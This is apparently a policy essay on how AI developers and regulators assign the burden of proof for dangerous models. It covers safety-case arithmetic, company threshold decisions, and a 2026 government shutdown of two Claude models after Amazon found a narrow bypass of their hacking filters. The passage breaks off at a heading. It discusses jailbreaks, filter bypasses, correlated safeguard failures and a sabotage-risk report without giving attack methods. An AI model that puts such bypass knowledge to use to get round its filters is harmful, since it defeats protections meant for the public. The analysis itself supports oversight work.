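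In the pump-controller example, safeguards that stop nine in ten intruders cut the added attacks from 10 a year to 1. Suppose somebody then posts a jailbreak and half of the intruders use it. While it works, the tool adds attacks at a rate of 5.5 a year, 5 from that half and 0.5 from the others. The company will exceed its limit of two added attacks a year if such jailbreaks work for more than about 2.7 months of the year in total. A regulator could write into the safety case that it must be reopened if jailbreaks work for longer than that.

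A second safeguard helps less than it seems to if it misses the same harmful requests as the first. Two safeguards that each stop 90 percent of harmful requests will together stop 99 percent only if they fail independently. If a developer builds its filter and its monitoring system from similar models, a request that gets past one may well get past the other.

Either argument can also stop applying when the product changes. Under OpenAI's policy, an earlier assessment may no longer apply if the company lets customers retrain a model, releases its weights or adds significant features. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds that the company records foreseeable conditions under which its justification for a release may no longer hold. Publishing those conditions would let outsiders notice when one occurred. Clymer and colleagues go further, proposing that auditors monitor each safety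 case and have the power to revoke approval when new evidence undermines the case.

### When a company can't rule out the danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models had, although it hadn't established that the model needed them. Its own policy at the time put the burden of proof on the company, which had to apply the stricter protections unless it had determined that a model was far enough below a capability threshold. That threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

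An earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had met that burden. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 did clearly better on the relevant tests, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tried before. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". Anthropic did conclude that Opus 4 didn't need the next, stricter level of protection.

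The new protections included filters that scanned requests and answers in real time, rewards for people who reported universal jailbreaks, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. At first the filters covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covered three other kinds of weapon. Testers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic said it knew how to fix. It aimed to strengthen the filters within days to weeks of the discovery of each jailbreak.

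OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The threshold was whether the product could give a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the product had reached this threshold, but applied the corresponding safeguards anyway.

The test results were mixed. ChatGPT agent did no better than OpenAI's earlier o3 model on hard virology questions, but it answered 4 of 10 questions that required searching obscure publications, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. The visiting experts thought the agent could significantly help people who already had laboratory experience, but they also found that it made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced user back by months.

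OpenAI's main reason was a form of the risk creep described earlier, since each new model was only slightly better than the last but the improvements added up. OpenAI later treated GPT-5 the same way. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, but it doesn't promise to always do so.

These decisions look sensible even though the later trial with 153 novices found no significant benefit from AI models from about the same period. If the extra filters cost users $1 million by blocking harmless requests, and would prevent $1 billion of damage if the model turned out to be dangerous, they are worth applying whenever the probability of danger is above about 0.1 percent. Nobody could have shown in mid-2025 that the probability was lower than that, even with the trial's results.

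However, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had to give up a release. Both sold their products with filters, which used a moderate amount of computing and annoyed a few customers. This is good evidence that a company will rule against itself when the consequences for its business are small, but much weaker evidence of what it would do if it had to shelve its best model.

### When a competitor is less careful

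Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

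In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argues that if it stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose the ability to do safety research on advanced models. It acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen. The new policy keeps the existing protections against biological and chemical weapons whatever competitors do. For the stronger safety standards that it recommends to the whole industry, it makes commitments that depend on its rivals:

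| What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it then commits to |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have a comparably powerful model | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

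The first two commitments cover only models powerful enough to speed up AI progress dramatically, and they require "clear" or "strong" evidence about other companies. Most likely, some rivals are close behind and nobody outside knows how good their safeguards are. Anthropic has not committed to delay in that case. The old policy required the company to stop if it lacked adequate protections, but now it can continue if it lacks evidence about competitors. It clarified in April that it is also free to pause.

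OpenAI's competitor clause, by contrast, lets the company relax safeguards it would otherwise require, but only after it has "rigorously" confirmed that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. As described earlier, OpenAI must also stay more protective than the rival, but this requires little if the rival has almost no safeguards, so most of the protection comes from the requirement not to meaningfully raise the overall risk.

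If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks, it must explain the comparison publicly and get approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. It has also promised to admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from everyone else's models. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded AI companies' safety commitments were worthless. That conclusion goes too far, because Anthropic still has these specific obligations.

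Anthropic's argument about competition may well be correct, but every company can make it, and a promise that a company drops under competitive pressure protects the public least when the public most needs it. Anthropic itself recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must make safety arguments and whether those arguments are adequate.

### Restricted access and two biology thresholds

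By 2026 the companies were applying similar reasoning to hacking. In March, GPT-5.4 Thinking became the first general-purpose model to which OpenAI applied the safeguards it requires for "High" cybersecurity capability, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, it relied on a version of the safeguards argument that OpenAI calls "trust-based access". According to this argument, the people who get the model won't use it to cause severe harm. The evidence covers how the company vets its users and how well those users protect their accounts. This evidence is little help in predicting what would happen if everyone had access, so the company has to make the argument again each time it adds a large group of users.

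For biology, Anthropic uses two thresholds. The lower one covers help for people with basic technical training in making chemical or biological weapons that already exist in some form. The higher one covers novel weapons. The February 2026 policy defined it as significant help for groups such as moderately funded teams with expert members in making weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as reaching the lower threshold. In November, it judged that the more advanced Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

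These judgments are compatible, because a model can help a novice follow a known method without being much use to experts trying to invent a new one. Under the February policy, crossing the higher threshold would mean extending the filters to a wider range of uses. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. That is a serious problem for an inability argument, which has to hold for as long as the product is on sale.

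Anthropic had also revised the definition of the higher threshold in May, saying it wanted to track the threat more accurately. It published a marked-up version, so outsiders can check what changed. Still, a company that can rewrite the threshold between two models has an option that a drug maker doesn't. Readers comparing judgments from before and after May need to know which definition applied to each.

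The amount of harm that counts also varies between companies, and even between one company's documents. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy new laws, covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An attack on a town's water supply that killed 60 people would meet only the second threshold.

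### The company as its own judge

Since 2025, Google DeepMind's rules have required an internal corporate governance body to approve the safety case before a model with certain dangerous capabilities becomes generally available (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the 2026 version, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. Under Anthropic's February policy, the chief executive and one other officer make the final decision.

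*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* makes the general objection that the public has to trust companies to define the thresholds, measure the risks honestly and act on the results, while commercial pressure pushes them to keep up with their rivals. A court would not let a litigant set the standard of proof, weigh the evidence and decide what follows from it.

The companies' best reply is that they have started giving outside evaluators access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of the research organisation METR would have access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with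 METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Embedding assessors in the company is better than testing a finished product for a few hours, because they can find out how hard the company looked for a dangerous skill, which an outsider can't tell from a score. But they have less power than bank examiners, who work for an authority that can give the bank orders. An assessor who finds a safety case unconvincing can say so in public, and the company's executives can still release the model.

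Assessors would be more useful if somebody had the job of arguing against the developer's safety case. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers read it alongside a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. For the pump-controller tool, the writer of the risk case would look for intruders the company hadn't tested and jailbreaks it hadn't tried. This would cost money, and somebody other than the developer should choose the writer.

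### What the tests can support

A second objection is that no judge, however independent, could reach a confident verdict with present methods. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous capabilities. Clymer and colleagues rated the available safety arguments on practicality, strength and whether they would work for very powerful systems, and none received the top rating on all three.

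Inability arguments have since become harder to make. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which its policy required only for models that had crossed the threshold.

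A developer that can't show that a model lacks a skill can assume the model has it and defend the safeguards instead. This is a reasonable way to deal with weak tests, and it answers part of the objection. But the safeguards have to be good enough, and the evidence for them is also incomplete. For a hosted tool whose worst plausible misuse is limited, a rough estimate and a quick way to switch it off may be enough. If the capability is help with engineering an epidemic, the developer may not be able to meet the burden yet.

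### Evidence that outsiders can read

Even a good safety argument is hard to trust if nobody outside the company can see what it is based on. After OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, *ChatGPT Agent*, a blog post about the product's safeguards, criticized the company's security standard as so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR but was writing in a personal capacity, makes a broader version of this complaint in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that companies' claims about the risk of people losing control of advanced AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, so it is premature to send in auditors to check them. She says companies and outside investigators should first produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

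Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could learn each other's methods in enough detail to try them, which legal and social barriers between competitors make difficult in private. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less than company employees from moving fast, could join the debate about standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Her example is METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. The report included an appendix on methods but not the investigators' prompts or code.

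Some evidence is dangerous to publish. Anthropic withheld details of the biological threats it had prioritised in 2025 because it didn't want to encourage anyone to attempt them. A list of the requests that got past a filter would be even more useful to an attacker. Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable.

But a developer can publish most of what a reader needs to judge a safety case for a single capability without showing people how to misuse it. The company behind the pump-controller tool could publish how many people tried to break its safeguards, how skilled they were, how long they spent, how often they succeeded and how long each gap stayed open. It could also publish how often the filter blocked legitimate engineers. The embedded assessors could check those figures against the full records and keep the working attacks confidential.

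## The June 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its safeguards made Claude Fable 5 safe enough for the public. Three days after the launch, the US government forced the company to take the model offline, along with Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version for vetted defenders. The research firm Gartner said no government had previously blocked an AI model that customers were already using, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*.

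### From launch to shutdown

A week before the launch, President Trump had issued an executive order on advanced AI. It set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government powerful models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. According to a source close to Anthropic cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company told the government several times that Fable 5 was coming, and officials didn't object.

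Anthropic released both models on June 9. Fable 5 had filters that blocked hacking requests, and the company kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. Testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic warned at the launch that somebody would probably find one eventually.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to get some security work past the filters. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the treasury secretary about it, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

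Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone, though Lutnick had not explicitly ordered a shutdown.

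On June 26 Lutnick allowed access to Mythos 5 to resume for an approved list of organisations. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

### Two accounts of the same flaw

Nobody disputes that Amazon found a bypass. The dispute is over how serious it was and what Anthropic did when it heard.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, said the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had also read a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It said the flaws found were minor and already known, and that other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

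David Sacks, a technology adviser to the president and former White House "AI czar", gave the administration's account the next day. He said that a trusted partner had shown officials the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or pull the model. Tom's Hardware reported him as saying that the government had then acted "reluctantly". In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) writes that Sacks described the bypass as making a "cyber weapon" operable.

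These accounts could both be true, though Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, concludes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that they can't. A company might well refuse to withdraw a product because the government has given it only a verbal account of a minor problem. Two anonymous sources do contradict each other directly. One, familiar with the administration's thinking, told Axios that Anthropic's opening position was "this is not a real issue" and that it would do nothing. The other, close to Anthropic, said the company never refused to resolve the matter. There is no public record of the calls.

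On June 12, Anthropic described Fable 5 as identifying flaws. On June 30, it added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which is closer to what an attacker needs. By then, Anthropic had run the same tasks on other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight that it tested on the exploit could write it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

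Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, but Amazon or the government could easily contradict them, and neither has done so publicly. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with it. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to be lifted, though most had presumably not seen the report.

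### The other reasons officials gave

According to Freifeld and Shepardson, in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He didn't give a jailbreak as the legal ground. He also didn't explain what those services would use the models for or why the risk had become urgent that week.

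Officials also told Axios that a few weeks before the shutdown, they had threatened Anthropic with export controls because an entity abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had got access to Mythos. The source close to Anthropic said the entity was a global telecom company, and that Anthropic had cut it off without needing a threat.

A third complaint was that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the new executive order, although the order was voluntary. An official also accused the company of releasing the model despite knowing it could be jailbroken, a possibility Anthropic had acknowledged at launch.

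In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global (2026)). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing unit. The government has not published that evaluation.

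Each of these grounds calls for a different remedy. A better filter would deal with Amazon's bypass but do nothing about a foreign company that got onto the list of Mythos users. The telecom incident is a better reason to restrict Mythos 5 than the bypass, because Mythos 5 was released with some of the hacking safeguards already lifted.

### What each side compared Fable 5 with

The disputed capability was finding software flaws and writing exploits for them. Anthropic compared what the bypass had produced with what other public models could do, and found no marginal risk. Officials seem to have considered what Fable 5 could do if someone bypassed all its filters. They told Axios that other companies' models weren't national security threats because none surpassed Mythos.

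Both comparisons could be accurate. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model, and Fable 5 is the same model behind filters. Epoch AI had found that the model's predecessor was months ahead of the trend in writing exploits. If a bypass unlocked all of that skill, Fable 5 would add a great deal of risk, regardless of what GPT-5.5 could do. So the argument depends on whether Amazon's narrow bypass was a sign of a wider weakness in the filters.

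The reported bypass was probably weak evidence of a serious hole. Anthropic says every safeguard in the industry has narrow bypasses. Suppose, for illustration, that testers would find one in 95 percent of models whose worst skills are well protected, and in 99 percent of models whose worst skills aren't. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.04, so an official who put the chance of a serious hole at 2 percent before reading the report should still put it at about 2 percent afterwards. The ratio would be higher if the same approach had also worked on much harder tasks. Anthropic says the approach exposed no skills unique to Mythos, and the government hasn't produced an example that did.

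Krikorian argues more broadly that the skill was spreading anyway. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated multi-step attack in two of ten tries and Mythos Preview in three. Chinese companies released new open-weight models around the time of the ban. He concedes that this doesn't prove anyone had caught up with Mythos. Ten tries are also far too few to tell the two American models apart.

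### Who had to prove what

Until Friday evening, Fable 5 stayed available unless the government acted. After the letter, both models stayed off unless Anthropic got permission, which moved the burden of proof to the company. The government didn't first have to meet even a burden of production, which requires presenting some initial evidence, as someone challenging a pesticide in the United States would.

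The letter was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence and takes effect at once. Kessler told Congress that such letters don't necessarily go through the interagency review that licence applications get, and that this one hadn't.

The regulation Lutnick cited allows such a letter when there is an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to a foreign military-intelligence user. It doesn't give a probability, and the government never said publicly how it applied that standard. Officials told Axios that any model at "Mythos level or above" would now have to go through the administration. Developers therefore know roughly when they need approval, but not how much evidence they need to get it.

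Anthropic complained that the government's standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if it applied to everyone. A rule against any jailbreak would have that effect, because perfect resistance is unattainable for now, as Reddie (2026) agrees in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. A rule covering only models at Mythos's level would have stopped far fewer releases, at least in June, but Anthropic could hardly have known which rule applied.

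Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick on June 18 for his evidentiary threshold, his technical evaluations and the criteria for restoring access. In their letter, published by Representative Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether the department had tested other models against the same standard.

Other developers soon acted as though they had the burden of proof too. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily, he answered that companies now know the government has "tools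 at our disposal".

### Narrower restrictions

The government had milder options, and it adopted versions of some of them two weeks later.

| Option | What would have stayed on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw only Fable 5 | Mythos 5, for vetted defenders | Doesn't stop a Mythos user from passing on access |
| Send every security request to a weaker model | Fable 5's other uses | A filter would still have to recognise those requests |
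| Exempt Anthropic's foreign employees | The company's own research on the models | An employee could leak something |
| Require licences only for countries of concern | Access for allies and most customers | Users can hide where they are |

Exempting the employees was the easiest of these. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, pointed out that the order might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Lutnick exempted the employees on June 26.

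Withdrawing only Fable 5 would also have made sense if the bypass was the real concern. The government restored Mythos 5 first, for users it had approved, which suggests as much. A ban on Fable 5 alone would have affected the public just as much but let defenders keep working. The European Union, for example, had been offered Mythos only days before the order cut it off, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

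A limit on only hostile countries would have added little, because Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries. The R Street Institute notes that the terms of the worldwide version didn't prevent an American from asking Fable 5 a question and forwarding the answer abroad. The order stopped this in practice only because Anthropic couldn't comply without cutting off Americans as well.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic could have blocked all security work on Friday afternoon and left the rest of Fable 5 running. It later trained a more precise filter in about two weeks. A cruder one might have taken much less time, but it would have blocked many more harmless requests from programmers.

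### Is using a hosted model an export?

American export controls cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, make or use a controlled item. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Anthropic's users receive the model's answers but not its weights.

For years the Commerce Department treated that sort of access as a service outside its export rules. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies have relied on and that remain on the department's website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to remote access. Critics reasonably ask why Congress would need to grant a power the department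 already had, though legislators sometimes pass laws just to remove doubt.

One of the government's two main replies relies on "distillation", which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. If a foreign laboratory can copy a model's skills by asking it enough questions, access begins to look like a transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the rules on deemed exports leave out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though skilled people can work backwards from it to the source code.

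Rozenshtein suggests the other reply, that some of the model's answers might themselves be controlled technology. Instructions for operating equipment or software that the rules already cover could qualify, and the user clearly receives them. This argument is stronger, but it would justify controlling only those answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't block them, which was the point in dispute.

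Lutnick's two legal grounds were also a poor fit for the order. The military-intelligence rule applies to a list of countries, but the order covered every foreigner, including Canadians. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gives some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on that ground unprecedented. The other ground was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the provision before. The House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they say the Act requires.

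No court has answered these questions, so the government can make the same claim of authority again. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

### The case for acting first

The order is easiest to defend as an emergency measure. On Thursday night one of the world's largest cloud companies told the government that a model available to hundreds of millions of people had a hole in its safeguards, and others called with concerns. If the hole was serious, foreign intelligence services could have been using it by the weekend, and ordinary rulemaking takes far longer than that. No later order could have undone their break-ins, but the government could easily undo a mistaken shutdown of a hosted model.

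The threshold formula partly supports this. Suppose that each day offline costs users $20 million, and that each day online would do $400 million of net harm if the bypass opened up Mythos's full skills. Shutting the model down is then the better choice if the chance that the bypass does this is above 4.8 percent. An official who had heard the warnings but hadn't yet studied the report might have put that chance at 10 percent.

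Keeping the model off longer doesn't change the threshold in this example, because the losses on both sides build up daily. But the probability should change as people test the model. If a few days of tests had lowered it to 1 percent, Fable 5 should have come back then. The emergency argument therefore holds for the first weekend but weakens steadily over the 18 days the controls lasted, unless officials learned something alarming that they haven't disclosed.

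The government may have had good reason to withhold the details from the public. A detailed explanation could have shown attackers how to repeat the bypass or revealed what US intelligence agencies knew about foreign hackers. Krikorian called the shutdown reckless but was inclined to believe the people who had seen the security briefings. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, concedes that the action may have been legitimate. Secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding the details from Anthropic, which already knew how its filters worked and was the only company that could repair them.

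### What critics feared it would do

Krikorian objects mainly that the government had no published threshold, no written technical finding and no way for anyone to contest the decision. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing regime, because it was arbitrary and came when customers already relied on the product.

Without stated reasons for the order, outsiders also couldn't rule out a grudge. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, but a White House official said it was completely unrelated to the dispute. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* observes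 that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by explaining the threat and the steps needed to remove it.

The episode could also discourage people from reporting flaws. Amazon's warning led to the recall of a product made by a company it had invested in. The next partner to find a bypass may prefer to tell the developer privately, or may search less thoroughly, while a competitor now has more reason to report one to the White House. A developer's own testers might hesitate to record their findings. This is a prediction, and there is no public evidence so far that reporting has fallen. Anthropic responded by inviting outside researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 through a dedicated programme.

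### How Anthropic got its models back

Fortune (2026) reported that officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns. Nobody published a list of those concerns. According to a letter from several senators, which Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) released in August, the two sides negotiated "outside of public view".

Access to Mythos 5 depended on who would use it. Lutnick wrote on June 26 that he had evaluated the "diversion risks" and found appropriate safeguards in place for certain trusted partners, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He kept the right to change the list of partners at any time.

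For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. An attacker who made 100 independent tries could still have up to about a 63 percent chance of getting something through, though the company says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to be useful. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one.

Anthropic didn't have to prove that no other bypass existed, which would have been impossible. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is a fair summary, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had supposedly justified the shutdown. CAISI's findings would be the best evidence in the dispute, but Krikorian says the administration told it to stop publishing while the order was in force.

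The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It isn't clear whether these promises were conditions of the deal. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick said publicly only that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which is too vague to settle the question.

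Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would measure how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would score low on the first two, but outsiders can't score it on the other two without seeing the report.

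The public still doesn't know what the five other companies told officials, whether the government explicitly approved Fable 5 before launch, as Anthropic says, or whether anyone used the bypass to cause harm. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework for reviewing future models was unpublished in mid-October. Another developer in Anthropic's position therefore couldn't look up what it would have to show.

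## Writing a rule that says who must prove what

Legislators can tell developers and regulators in advance what each would have to prove by deciding what triggers a restriction, who has to act first, who has the burden of proof, how strong the evidence must be, how much of the product a restriction may cover, how long it lasts, who reviews it, and how the developer gets the capability back.

The most detailed American attempt at such a rule is section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill. The section would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict an AI model in an emergency. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July, a month after the Commerce Department used export controls to force Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The table compares it with an Anthropic draft bill that leaked in October, the European Union's AI Act, and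 Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025.

| Choice | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | A different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A present or impending risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage | EU ban on "nudification" apps: the type of product |
| First mover | The Commerce Secretary, acting alone | Anthropic's draft: Commerce must first persuade a court |
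| Burden of proof | The Secretary, if the developer asks for a hearing | EU AI Act: the developer of a very large model must show that it poses no systemic risk, or accept extra duties |
| Standard | "Adequate evidence" | Montana: the restriction must be "demonstrably necessary" |
| Scope | All or part of one model's use | EU ban: one use, for every developer |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | EU ban: until legislators change it |
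| Review | A court can reject a final order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful | Anthropic's draft: the court decides every question for itself |
| Restoration | The developer applies, and the Secretary answers within 14 days | EU AI Act: a developer whose model the Commission has singled out can ask it to look again after six months |

### What counts as an emergency

Section 8 covers only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The official who would run the scheme may raise that figure but not lower it. This is backwards, because developers keep finding ways to get the same skill from less computing, and a dangerous model trained with fewer operations would never come under section 8. Counting operations is a reasonable way to decide who has to file paperwork, since nobody has to prove any danger first, but an emergency power should depend on how dangerous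 the model is.

The harm must also come from a single incident. If the pump-controller tool led to ten small break-ins a year, the Secretary couldn't act unless one of them might hurt more than 50 people. Fake nude pictures wouldn't qualify no matter how many people they hurt.

The bill also sets a baseline. A model's help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available". The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) uses the wording "not otherwise publicly available". A separate clause excludes information that people can already get in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model).

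These clauses may set different baselines. Under the separate clause, a developer can't excuse its model by pointing to a rival chatbot, because that clause compares the model with books, websites and other sources. But the words "not publicly available" have no such limit, so a developer could argue that anything a rival's public model will do is already available. Anthropic made much the same argument in June, when it showed that other models could find the flaws in Amazon's report. The Secretary could answer that this reading makes the separate clause almost pointless. Congress could prevent the dispute by adding a sentence on whether rival models count.

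### Forty-five days, then ninety

In an emergency, the Secretary first issues a provisional order, which requires only a "preliminary determination" that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary normally has to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step by explaining in writing why there is no time. The order must describe where the risk comes from, what the developer has to stop doing and what would end the restriction.

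Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on March 1. The developer has until March 11 to ask for a hearing, and if it waits until that day, the Secretary must decide by April 10. The order lapses by April 15 unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order, which needs a written finding with reasons. A final order issued on April 15 would lapse on July 14. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, as often as necessary, but must make a new finding each time based on current facts.

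The Secretary can't avoid the 45-day limit by issuing another provisional order on the same facts. If the government does nothing, the restriction ends. This is one of the bill's best features, because an official with no deadline could easily leave a needless restriction in place.

An order can cover any part of a model's use, including particular users, purposes or means of access. It can also apply only while certain safeguards are missing. The Secretary could therefore stop the public from using a model to write exploits, while still letting vetted defenders do so and leaving the model's other uses available.

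A narrow order is much easier to justify than a broad one. To illustrate, suppose that a model, if dangerous, has a 5 percent chance of causing an incident that does $1 billion of damage over 45 days, for an expected harm of $50 million. Taking the whole model offline would cost its users $20 million a day, or $900 million in total. Under the threshold formula, the Secretary would have to be about 95 percent sure that the model is dangerous. If switching off one capability would remove the same risk and cost users $1 million a day, or $45 million in total, the threshold would fall to about 47 percent. Section 8 should require the Secretary to start with the narrowest order that would work, but it only requires the Secretary to lift any part of an order that turns out to be unnecessary.

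### What "adequate evidence" might mean

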